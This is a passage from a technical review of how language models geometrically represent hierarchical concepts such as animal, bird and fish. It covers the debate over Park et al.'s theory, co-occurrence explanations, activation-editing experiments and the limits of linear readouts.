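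These relations depend on how we define angles as well as steering. Doubling the second coordinate of every word and halving that of every activation doesn't change any score, but it moves "sparrow" to (1, 2) and "trout" to (1, −2). The vector for "animal" is still (1, 0), but the vector for "bird" that satisfies Theorem 4 becomes (1.6, 0.8). Their difference is (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with "animal" is 0.6 instead of zero. The vector that steers from other animals to birds no longer points the same way as the step from "trout" to "sparrow", so the new coordinates don't correspond to a causal inner product. Evidence for the right angles is therefore also evidence about whether whitening is a good estimate of a causal inner product.

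### Categories as polytopes

A category is a list of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile. Park et al. represent it by the convex hull of the alternatives' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. The convex hull of finitely many points is a polytope. In the example, the hull of "bird" and "fish" is the line segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1), with "animal" at its midpoint.

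This definition also gives a polytope to an arbitrary list such as dog, sandwich and running. For natural categories, Park et al. prove that the alternatives' vectors form a simplex if the alternatives exclude one another and the model can assign them any probabilities. A simplex is a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on a single line, no movement along that line could make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. If they form a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely and leaves those odds unchanged.

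Relation (b) implies that the simplex is at right angles to the parent's vector. A whole hierarchy then consists of simplices in mutually orthogonal subspaces, for example one for the choice between animal and plant and another for the kind of animal. A simplex can represent more than two mutually exclusive categories, which a pair of opposite directions can't. But a simplex with $k$ corners needs $k - 1$ dimensions. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and 256,000 tokens, so the exact theory can't hold for every distinction between single words.

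### Tests on Gemma-2B

Park et al. tested concepts from WordNet. Each concept's members were all words at or below it in the hierarchy, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, that were single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. They kept concepts with at least 50 such words, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups. The variant finds a direction along which the concept's words lie far from the origin on average but differ little from one another. Averaging the word vectors also works, but the individual words then scatter more widely around the expected value.

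The first test fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words and held out the other 30%. A word's score was its dot product with the vector, divided by the vector's squared length. This score should be 1 for members of the concept and 0 for non-members. For most concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. In a shuffled control, the held-out words averaged close to 0, so a vector fitted to some members of a meaningless group did not generalize to the others.

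For the second test, a steering calculation, the researchers took the difference between the vectors for two parent concepts, scaled it to length one, and computed how much adding it would change the log odds between pairs of words.

| Steering vector | Change in its own contrast | Contrast between two children | Change in the children's contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
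| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change on average. The numbers after the plus-minus signs are standard deviations over word pairs, and for reptiles and mammals they matter more than the averages. The definition requires no change for any pair, but a typical mammal-reptile pair changes by about 1.2 in either direction, which multiplies or divides its odds by more than three. Two random words from a whitened vocabulary differ by about 1.4 along any direction of length one, so a given mammal and reptile are only slightly closer along the vector than two unrelated words. Park et al. also fitted the vectors for this table on all the words,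 including those they then measured. The activation cancels out of the formula, so the change doesn't depend on the text. The test therefore measures how the unembedding vectors are arranged and involves no generated output.

In a third test, they compared the concepts' vectors with one another. Concepts close together in WordNet, including siblings such as mammal and bird, had similar vectors. With shuffled vectors, siblings became nearly orthogonal, and only pairs in which one concept's word list contained the other's remained similar.

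Park et al. expected siblings to be similar because both contain the parent's vector. But the result is hard to reconcile with an exact reading of Theorem 4. In the toy space, where the theory holds exactly, "bird" and "fish" both contain "animal" and are still orthogonal, because their other components cancel the shared one. Park et al. note that a concept's estimated vector is close to the average of its words. If the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are similar, then mammal words must on average have a clearly positive dot product with "bird", whereas the theorem implies it should be zero. The held-out test couldn't detect this, because its non-members were random words, few of which name animals. Gemma's vectors seem to separate birds from the vocabulary as a whole better than from other animals.

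### Joy, sadness and nonsense

In their critique of this theory, Golechha and colleagues reran the published code on word lists for which they expected different geometry. One list contained words for emotions, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. They expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the vectors were orthogonal, and the plots looked much like those for animals. Another list had five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated objects, and these also showed orthogonality and formed simplices. They then replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones and still found both patterns for the animal categories.

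Their explanation begins with whitening, which can make all token vectors orthogonal if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Every consistent hierarchy then satisfies Theorem 8, however absurd. In the toy space, for example, the vectors for "sparrow", "trout" and "oak" are orthogonal and equally long. For the invented concept "sparrow or oak", the average of the two word vectors, $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + w + \sqrt{2}\,p)$, satisfies Theorem 4. Subtracting this average from the vector for "sparrow" gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + w - \sqrt{2}\,p)$, which is orthogonal to the average. The invented parent therefore satisfies relation (a), just as "animal" does.

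Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal, but the critics argue that it makes them nearly so. The cosine between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. The four relations should therefore hold approximately for invented hierarchies too. The measured cosines would be evidence about meaning only if they were clearly smaller in magnitude than this chance level.

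A similar argument applies to polytopes. A few random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form a simplex, because a line or plane through some of them almost never contains another. This simplex has no volume in the full space, so the vector for an unrelated concept will almost certainly lie outside it.

The critics also object to the causal inner product. Its definition requires some pairs of directions to be orthogonal but doesn't rule out orthogonality for any pair, so an inner product that made nearly everything orthogonal would satisfy it. They consider the resulting coordinates unsuitable for studying models, partly because opposites stop looking like opposites and a researcher can no longer steer towards sadness by subtracting joy. They also doubt that a pair of words identifies a single concept, since the step from "king" to "queen" could stand for gender, a change of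 initial letter from k to q, or the next lower card in a deck.

The objection about joy and sadness is the weakest, because the theory predicts that result. A sadness word is not a member of "joy", so its dot product with the vector for "joy" should be zero, just as for "trout" and "bird". In the theory, the opposites are the siblings' differences from their parent, which are $w$ for "bird" and $-w$ for "fish". Steering from joy to sadness means adding the difference between the two vectors. The example does show that these right angles don't distinguish opposites from categories that merely exclude each other. The objections about nonsense categories and random vectors are more serious, since the theory gives no reason to expect a semantic pattern in either.

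### Random parents, shuffled vectors and split word lists

The published version of the theory includes three controls for relation (a). They all measure the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. This cosine should be zero.

In the first control, Park et al. replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. This shows that relation (a) isn't simply a result of high dimensionality. If a child and a random "parent" are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine is −0.71, because subtracting the parent's vector leaves a component pointing opposite to it. The cosine is zero only if the child's vector is the parent's vector plus a component orthogonal to it. But this can hold even if the parent is meaningless, so the control doesn't address the objection about nonsense categories.

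The second control used shuffled vectors, which keeps the structure of the word lists but removes their meaning. The Park group described this in a reply to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, as equivalent to testing random concepts with the same inclusions. The cosines remained close to zero. On this point the published results agree with the critics, and Park et al. explain why. Suppose that the word vectors are orthogonal, that each has squared length $d$, and that a concept's vector is the average of its words. If the parent has $N$ words, its vector has squared length $d/N$. The child's vector has the same dot product with it, whatever the number of words in the child, because all of the child's words are also in the parent. Thus

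$$v_{\text{child}} \cdot v_{\text{parent}} = \lVert v_{\text{parent}} \rVert^2 = \frac{d}{N},$$

and the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent. The right angle comes from using the same words twice.

The third control partly removes this overlap. Park et al. fitted each concept's vector on its own random 70% of words, so some words in the child's sample were missing from the parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero with Gemma's real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors, about nine times the chance spread of 0.02. Relation (d), the verb hierarchy and LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results. The critics' nonsense categories correspond to the shuffled vectors, so this control separates meaningful categories from nonsense, which the earlier plots could not do.

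Under the same simplifying assumptions, the cosine of −0.2 follows from the sampling. The parent's average now covers only $0.7N$ words, so its squared length rises to $d/(0.7N)$, while its dot product with the child stays at about $d/N$. For a parent with three times as many words as the child, this gives a cosine of −0.19. The cosine does not drop this way for real vectors because the missing words resemble the sampled ones, so an "animal" vector fitted on some animals also fits the others, as the held-out test had already shown. The control is therefore strong evidence that the words of a WordNet category share a component, but weaker evidence that the model arranges parents and children at right angles.

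Averaging also partly explains the orthogonality. If each of a parent category's words belongs to exactly one child category, and each category's vector is the plain average of its words' vectors, then the children's differences from the parent, weighted by their number of words, sum to zero. The weighted average of their dot products with the parent must therefore be zero in any geometry. The cosines are also small for individual children, which is informative because averaging would allow one child to lie far out along the parent's direction if another lay closer in.

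When Park et al. centred Gemma's vectors but didn't whiten them, the right angles disappeared. They take this as support for the causal inner product, but it also fits the critics' view that whitening produces the orthogonality. Whitening can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled vectors fail the third control even though shuffling only changes which word has which vector and leaves the set of whitened vectors unchanged.

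The dispute is largely about which results used separate words for fitting and checking. The plots of animals in two and three dimensions, the steering table and the polytopes all used vectors fitted on every available word, and the critics showed that the same plots appear even without semantic structure. None of the published controls tests the polytopes, so the triangle of mammal, bird and fish follows from the theory but so far has no evidence of its own. The critique does not undermine the tests with held-out or independently sampled words. These tests support the claim that most WordNet concepts have a vector, and that the geometry is consistent with relations (a) and (d), though *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* reports that vectors built from co-occurrence alone also come close to satisfying relation (a).

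### Single tokens and the final layer

The theory defines a concept by the tokens that have it, which excludes anything that no single token expresses. Most names of baseball players, for example, take several tokens. The critics also mention sycophancy and truthfulness, which are properties of a whole answer and have no list of member words. A token also has the same unembedding vector in every context, so a word with two meanings contributes the same vector to both concepts.

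The theory also covers only the last step of the model, where activations are multiplied by unembedding vectors. Whitening uses these vectors, and inner layers have no equivalent. Park et al. leave the geometry of those layers open, and *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) still lists it as future work. Park et al. suggest using SAEs to look for differences such as bird minus animal, but researchers often train SAEs on inner layers, which limits what the results can contribute to the study of SAEs.

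In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) avoid both restrictions. For each domain and level of a hierarchy, they fit a linear map from the activation of a child, such as "Tokyo", in one layer to that of its parent, "Japan", in a later layer. Running the map backwards gives each parent a vector in the earlier layer. The predicted parent is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Across five domains, including people and organisms, the method predicted the right parent from Llama 3.1 8B's activations 75% of the time, compared with 40% for vectors made by averaging the children. In all four models they studied, accuracy fell below 2% when they shuffled the parents' labels.

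Parent concepts are thus linearly decodable from inner layers, for names of several tokens as well as single words. However, picking the best match among candidate parents requires weaker conditions than the geometry in Theorem 4. It works as long as the right parent scores highest, even if a concept's members have different dot products with its vector and the non-members' dot products are well above zero.

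## Whether models use the hierarchy or only inherit it from word statistics

Park et al. derived their right angles from the requirement that steering a model by adding the vector for "animal" should not change its choice between birds and fish. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart obtain nearly the same geometry from the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to occur together in text. If language models get their hierarchy this way, its presence in the vectors is poor evidence that the models reason with it.

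### From counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ co-occur, meaning that they appear close together in a text, and let $P_i$ be the overall frequency of word $i$. The entry for the two words is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

It is zero if the words co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, positive if they co-occur more often, and never above 2. Nava and Wyart took their counts from English Wikipedia. They removed every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun, counted pairs up to 16 places apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. They then averaged the entries by distance, which is the number of is-a links between two words. The average falls roughly exponentially with distance $d$:

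$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}.$$

A parent and child, at distance 1, have an entry of 0.57, so they co-occur about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. The factor is about 1.2 for siblings, at distance 2, and barely above 1 for pairs at distance 4.

Word2vec's training moves the dot product of two word vectors towards the pair's entry in this table. The vectors have too few dimensions to match every entry, so they keep only the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as Dhruva Karkada and others showed in 2025 for a slightly simplified version of the training. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of every word's vector, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue, so the words are most spread out along the coordinates with the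 largest eigenvalues.

### Why broad splits come first

In an example tree of seven words, "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", "plant" has the children "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has the children "bird" and "fish". Swapping "bird" and "fish" changes none of the distances in the tree, so it doesn't change the table either if the table's entries depend only on distance.

This symmetry determines the eigenvectors. For example, the vector that is 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and zero for all other words is an eigenvector. When it is multiplied by the table, every other word gets zero, because it is equally far from "bird" and "fish" and their contributions cancel. "Bird" gets $f(0) - f(2)$ and "fish" gets the negative of that, so the eigenvalue is $f(0) - f(2) = 1.80$. The same cancellation works for whole branches. Theorem 1 states that every eigenvector can take one of two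 forms. It either gives words on the same level the same value, or contrasts the two branches below a single word and is zero everywhere else.

Theorem 2 puts the eigenvectors in order, assuming that $f$ is positive and decreasing. A table of positive numbers always has a leading eigenvector whose values are all positive, so the largest eigenvalue belongs to a direction that all the words share. Among the contrasts, the strongest one at the top of the tree has an eigenvalue at least as large as any further down. The reason is that a contrast higher up covers more levels. For "bird" against "fish" there is one level and one number, 1.80. For plants against animals there are two levels, and the calculation reduces to a matrix with two rows:

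$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.80 & 0.74 \\ 0.74 & 2.11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper left number is again $f(0) - f(2)$, because "plant" and "animal" are siblings too. Adding a row and a column to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue, and here the eigenvalue rises to 2.71. The 0.74 is positive because "plant" is closer to flowers and trees than to birds and fish, so the two levels reinforce each other.

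| Direction | Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

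Two-dimensional vectors would keep only the first two rows, which separate plants from animals but put "bird" and "fish" at the same point. The finer splits need the next two dimensions. Since these have equal eigenvalues, any linear combination of them is also an eigenvector, and in real data the two splits usually appear mixed. The three remaining eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The first mainly contrasts "organism" with the four most specific words, so a contrast between levels of the hierarchy has an eigenvalue almost as large as those of the fine splits.

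The theory does not distinguish siblings that exclude each other from siblings that can apply to the same thing. With enough dimensions, the dot product of either kind of pair is $f(2)$, or 0.17. For "bird" and "fish", which exclude each other, the value is slightly positive because texts about one often mention the other. This fits the similarity between siblings' vectors that was hard to reconcile with Park et al.'s theorem.

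### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

The theorems hold exactly only if all words on a level have the same number of children, and WordNet is far less regular. Nava and Wyart therefore sampled regular trees from it. Each tree had 15 words on four levels, with two children for every word above the lowest level. They kept only nouns that are single tokens in Gemma-2B and discarded words without a clear main sense, which left 11,735 nouns. From these they drew up to 5,000 trees below each of 21 starting words. They built the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table instead of training a network, and used 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma.

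For each tree, they compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by $f$ with those of the actual dot products. They measured how much the spaces spanned by the first $k$ eigenvectors from each side overlap. The measure is 1 for a perfect match and averages $k/15$ for random directions. Comparing sets rather than individual eigenvectors avoids the problem that eigenvectors for splits with equal eigenvalues can mix.

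Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors matched the theory better than two shuffled controls. One control shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary, and the other shuffled them only among the 15 words of a tree, which kept the same vectors but put them in the wrong positions. The second control is needed because related words tend to have similar vectors wherever they are in the tree. The match also held without whitening, as long as the vectors were centred, so it is stronger evidence of hierarchy in Gemma than the right angles, which disappeared when Park et al. left out whitening.

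The co-occurrence model also comes close to those right angles. In the seven-word tree, if the vector for the concept "animal" is the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish", the cosine between it and the step from it to "bird" is −0.04. If the plant average is used instead, as a wrong parent, the cosine is −0.56. However, the animal average includes "bird", and without it the cosine drops to −0.51, so in a tree this small the near-orthogonality comes mostly from using the same word twice. Nava and Wyart ran the test on the full hierarchy with a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, as Park et al. had done in their strictest control. Vectors built from $f$ alone again gave cosines near zero, with more scatter than Gemma's, and shuffling moved them away from zero.

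These vectors contain no information about Gemma or any other network, so the near-orthogonality of parents and their children's differences isn't by itself evidence that a model has a mechanism for hierarchy. A model could still have one, since such a mechanism could produce the same pattern.

The match was much weaker for activations inside the network than for the unembedding vectors. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B single words such as "Animal", without a sentence around them, and took the activations from the middle layer. The alignment was still above both controls. They did not try other layers or prompts, where the theory may fit better, but so far the strong evidence for it comes from the unembedding vectors.

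### How prediction could learn the same structure

Word2vec learns from pairs of words, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token from everything before it. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) connect the two with a different table, whose rows are words and whose columns are contexts. Each entry records whether the word ever follows the context in the training text. They subtract each column's average, then split the table into singular factors, which are like eigenvectors but come in pairs, with one list of values for the words and one for the contexts.

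Zhao and Thrampoulidis give an example using sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is", completed by a suitable plant or animal. The largest factor separates plants from animals among the words, and "uses sunlight for food" from "hunts in groups" among the contexts. The second-largest factor separates mammals from other animals. Combining the signs of a few factors picks out nested groups: animals, then mammals, then felines. They also show that, with a squared-error objective, a network learns the factors with larger singular values sooner, so broad categories would appear early in training and narrow ones later.

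The proof assumes that training can choose every context's vector freely, as if the model's layers could produce any output, and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words. Still, the argument makes it less surprising that Gemma's unembedding vectors resemble word2vec's, since next-token prediction also rewards giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

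The parallelograms of word analogies have a related explanation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* supposes that each word has several yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence separately. When the effects are weak, the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table each encode a single attribute, and the eigenvectors that encode combinations of attributes have much smaller eigenvalues. Word vectors built from only the leading eigenvectors therefore have the same difference between "king" and "queen" as between "man" and "woman".

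The statistics behind such patterns involve many words besides the ones in the pattern. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed all sentences in which two months occur together, and the months still formed a circle in the word vectors. Many other words vary with the season and so carry the same information. If hierarchies work the same way, "sparrow" could end up near "bird" even if the two words never shared a sentence, because both occur with "nest" and "feathers". Showing that a model had rarely seen the pair would then not rule out a statistical origin.

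Other theories concern the training process. Jiang and colleagues, whose argument about equal odds and gradient descent is described above, simulated networks with three to seven yes-or-no concepts and random dependencies among them. The steps for a given concept became almost parallel, with average cosines of at least 0.97, and gradient descent also aligned each concept's direction in the activations with its direction in the unembedding vectors. They also compared LLaMA-2's activations for French sentences and their Spanish translations. The average difference was most similar to the differences between French and Spanish words, but the similarity was far lower than in the simulations.

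Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how parallel such steps become. Suppose that objects differ in shape and colour. The step from circle to square can be measured among red objects and among blue ones, and the cosine between the two steps is 1 if shape has a single direction. What lowers it is an interaction, a component that separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the interaction relative to shape in the network's inputs, and $\nu_y$ the same ratio in the outputs it has to learn. In a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps, the cosine ends up at

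$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

If the interaction is a quarter as strong as shape in both the inputs and the outputs, the cosine is 0.6. If the interaction is absent from either, the cosine is 1. In networks that start from very small weights, the cosine gets close to 1 early in training and stays there for a long time before it declines, so a researcher's result can depend on when training stopped. In ReLU networks, removing the interaction from the outputs no longer guarantees parallel steps, and the inputs matter more.

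Yang and colleagues also prove that common nonlinear functions generally weaken the alignment. In Gemma 4, they replaced one such function in the last block before the final activations with the identity function. The alignment rose for all 18 language pairs they tested, and linear readouts did about one percentage point better on new contexts. The theory concerns two concepts that vary independently, so its formula doesn't cover a hierarchy, where the choice between bird and fish arises only for animals.

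### Maps from child to parent

Word counts can explain where a hierarchy could come from, but not how a model's layers use it. Sakata and colleagues provide some evidence on this by fitting linear maps from children to parents in hierarchies of locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each model, they kept only the pairs it answered correctly in a multiple-choice question, because they wanted to find how it represents relations it has learned.

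For each domain and level they fitted a separate map, 12 in all. Take the step from city to country. A prompt asks for the parent of "Tokyo", and $s$ is the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer, which is layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in layer 21 is $o$. Sakata and colleagues computed how small changes to $s$ would change $o$, and averaged the results over eight examples to obtain a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ with

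$$o \approx W s + b.$$

To run the map backwards, they inverted only the strongest components of $W$. For "Japan", they averaged the resulting vectors of its children and scaled the average to length one. The labels alone would be enough to produce a vector for Japan, for example by averaging its cities, but this method also uses the model's own computation.

To change a parent, they subtracted the old parent's vector from the child's activation and added the new one's, at every layer:

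$$h \leftarrow h + \beta \lVert h \rVert (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}).$$

The factor $\beta$ was around 0.1. They counted an edit as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

| Model | Correct parent identified | Successful edits | Successful edits with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 57% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 56% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 47% | 0.1% |
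| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 35% | 1.4% |

The random directions had the same length as the real ones, so the success of the edits depends on the vectors' direction. The vectors also did better than those of a standard linear classifier, which identified 55% of parents in Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded in 35% of edits. Results varied by domain. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the parents of organisms 76% of the time, but only 12% of edits in that domain worked, so the output depended little on the directions that decoded the hierarchy.

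The criterion for success is lenient because it compares only two of the answers. In a separate set of edits, the new parent came first among all the options 31–38% of the time, up from at most 2% without editing. As a side effect, 21% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about names that belonged to neither parent became wrong. However, changing the examples in the prompt from multiple-choice questions to plain statements such as "Tokyo is part of Japan" raised the average success rate in Llama 3.1 8B from 56% to 80%.

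### One hierarchy or several

Sakata and colleagues found that identification and editing in Llama 3.1 8B both worked best when they kept only about 150–250 of the thousands of dimensions of the matrix $W$. This helps explain why Nava and Wyart found such a weak match in the middle layers. A hierarchy can occupy a small part of the space, where a fitted map will recover it, without shaping the directions in which the activations vary most.

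The dimensions that matter differ between domains. A map fitted on one domain often still identified parents in another, but edits with it succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. A single map fitted on all the domains together identified 66% of parents in Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded in 36% of edits, compared with 75% and 56% for the separate maps. The comparison slightly favours the separate maps, because only they were fitted on pairs that the model knew. Even so, a map learned on people should have worked better for editing places if the model had one general direction from a thing to its category.

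Sakata and colleagues nevertheless report that vectors in different domains are arranged in similar ways. They used persistent homology, which treats vectors as points, grows a ball around each and records the sizes at which the balls merge into groups or form loops. These records can be compared across domains without matching each city to an animal. The average distance between records was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a control. The controls were random vectors and nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews. But the domains' vectors had been through the fitted maps and had length one, while the nouns' activations came straight from a layer. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the processing. A fairer control would put unrelated words with invented parents through the same maps.

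### Moving Tokyo to France

A stronger test of hierarchy is whether a change to one link carries over to the links above it. If Tokyo were in France, it would also be in Western Europe and in Europe. Sakata and colleagues edited Tokyo's country from Japan to France and then asked the model separately for Tokyo's country, region and continent. For comparison, they also moved cities to countries in the same region. Moving Tokyo to China, for example, should leave the answers "Eastern Asia" and "Asia" unchanged.

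In Llama 3.1 8B, edits meant to move a location to another continent changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Edits meant to move a location to another country in the same region changed the country in 42% of cases and left both the region and the continent correct in 85%. In one successful case, an edit moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia.

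The edits thus have consequences that respect the hierarchy, but the continent changed twice as often as the country. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should change at most about as often. A simpler explanation is that the vector for "part of France" contains a component for Europe, so adding it shifts every answer about Tokyo toward Europe, and the broad answers change first. The 85% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an edit that does nothing preserves the region too. Across all five domains, 86% of the failed changes left the model's top answer unchanged.

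Word statistics would also produce such a shared component. Texts about France mention Europe, and in the co-occurrence theory, the split between broad branches contributes to the vector of every word below them. Sakata and colleagues found that edits succeeded slightly more often when the child and the new parent had popular Wikipedia pages, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.22. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Merullo and others found: the linear representation of a relation is better when its two terms co-occur more often in the training text.

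The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they seem to. Nava and Wyart write that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it", which is a claim about its cause. A structure that comes from word counts can still affect the output. Structure in the unembedding vectors almost certainly does, because each token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final activation. An activation that favours birds will also raise the scores of other animals somewhat if their vectors share a component with those of birds. The edits show that directions for parent categories also affect the output from inside the network, at least in some domains and models.

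But these experiments don't show that the model has a general way of using is-a relations, such as applying what it knows about animals to a new kind of animal because it has classified the new kind as an animal. All the pairs tested are familiar, so the model could have learned a city's country, region and continent as three separate facts during training. Invented categories would be a better test. A prompt could give a new animal a made-up name and define it only by its parent category, so that the training text would contain no co-occurrences for it. Researchers could then edit the parent and check whether the model's answers about the animal's other properties also changed.

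## What linear readouts can and cannot enforce about inclusion and exclusion

Suppose three linear readouts test for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and all three classify every word in a test set correctly. They could still be inconsistent elsewhere in the space, for example by classifying a point as a bird but not as an animal, or as both a bird and a fish. An elementary argument shows that separate readouts can almost never rule this out. When inclusion and exclusion hold, it is because the model's activations lie outside the regions where the readouts are inconsistent.

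### Nested and disjoint half-spaces

A readout with vector $w$ and threshold $t$ accepts the half-space of points $x$ with $w \cdot x > t$. The vector $w$ is the half-space's normal, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the half-space.

One half-space lies inside another only if their normals point the same way. If the normals $w_1$ and $w_2$ point in different directions, moving along some direction $u$ lowers the score on $w_2$ without lowering the score on $w_1$. When the normals are opposite, $u$ can be $w_1$. Otherwise, $u$ can be the component of $-w_2$ orthogonal to $w_1$. A point that starts in the $w_1$ half-space and moves far enough along $u$ stays in that half-space but ends up outside the $w_2$ half-space.

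Two half-spaces are disjoint only if their normals point in opposite directions. If they are disjoint, each lies inside the complement of the other. That complement is itself a half-space with the normal reversed, so the argument about nesting applies.

Separate readouts therefore can't keep three exclusive concepts apart over the whole space. If the normals for "bird" and "fish" are both opposite to the normal for "mammal", they point the same way, and any point far enough in that direction reads as both a bird and a fish. Two exclusive children can't both lie inside one parent either, because both would need the parent's normal, and half-spaces with the same normal overlap. Separate readouts can enforce a hierarchy everywhere only if it is a chain, such as animal, bird and sparrow, in which all the readouts use the same vector with rising thresholds.

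Extra dimensions don't help, because the argument needs only the plane that contains the two normals. Having more readouts than dimensions helps little. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) studies classifiers that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. If the readout vectors are linearly independent, every combination of answers occurs somewhere in the space. With more readouts than dimensions, some combinations become impossible. But in a space of 2,048 dimensions, any 2,048 readouts will normally still be independent, so an impossible combination has to involve at least 2,049 labels, and a point can still be classified as both bird and fish.

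Meaning doesn't determine which combinations of labels a linear classifier can output. Grivas and colleagues trained a classifier with 8,921 labels and 50 dimensions to label hospital records. It could not output one combination of seven active labels for any input, although a record in the test data had exactly those labels.

### A bird that is no animal

The toy vectors for "sparrow", "trout" and "rock" show both kinds of contradiction. As before, the concept vectors are $a$ for "animal", $a + w$ for "bird" and $a - w$ for "fish". Thresholds of 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "bird" and "fish" classify all three words correctly.

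| Point | Animal score (above 0.5) | Bird score (above 1) | Fish score (above 1) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow, $a + w$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | animal, bird |
| trout, $a - w$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | animal, fish |
| rock, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| $3a$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | animal, bird, fish |
| $-a + 3w$ | −1 | 2 | −4 | bird |

Seven of the eight possible combinations of answers occur somewhere in this plane. The missing one is yes to bird and fish but no to animal, because the bird and fish scores always add up to twice the animal score.

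Fairly small steering steps produce these contradictions. Adding $a$ to the sparrow's vector at a strength above 1 makes it read as a fish as well as a bird. Subtracting $a$ at a strength between 0.5 and 1 makes it read as a bird but not as an animal. But inside the triangle formed by the three words, the readouts never contradict each other. The midpoint between "sparrow" and "trout", for example, reads as an animal that is neither a bird nor a fish.

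### When the data are enough

Readouts used to classify ordinary text only need to agree on the activations that such text produces. A researcher can check this by counting contradictions on held-out text, and if there are few, it doesn't matter for this purpose that the half-spaces overlap elsewhere. Some overlap is useful. If a sentence mentions both a sparrow and a trout and the model adds their vectors, the result is $2a$, which the readouts correctly classify as both bird and fish, even though no single animal is both.

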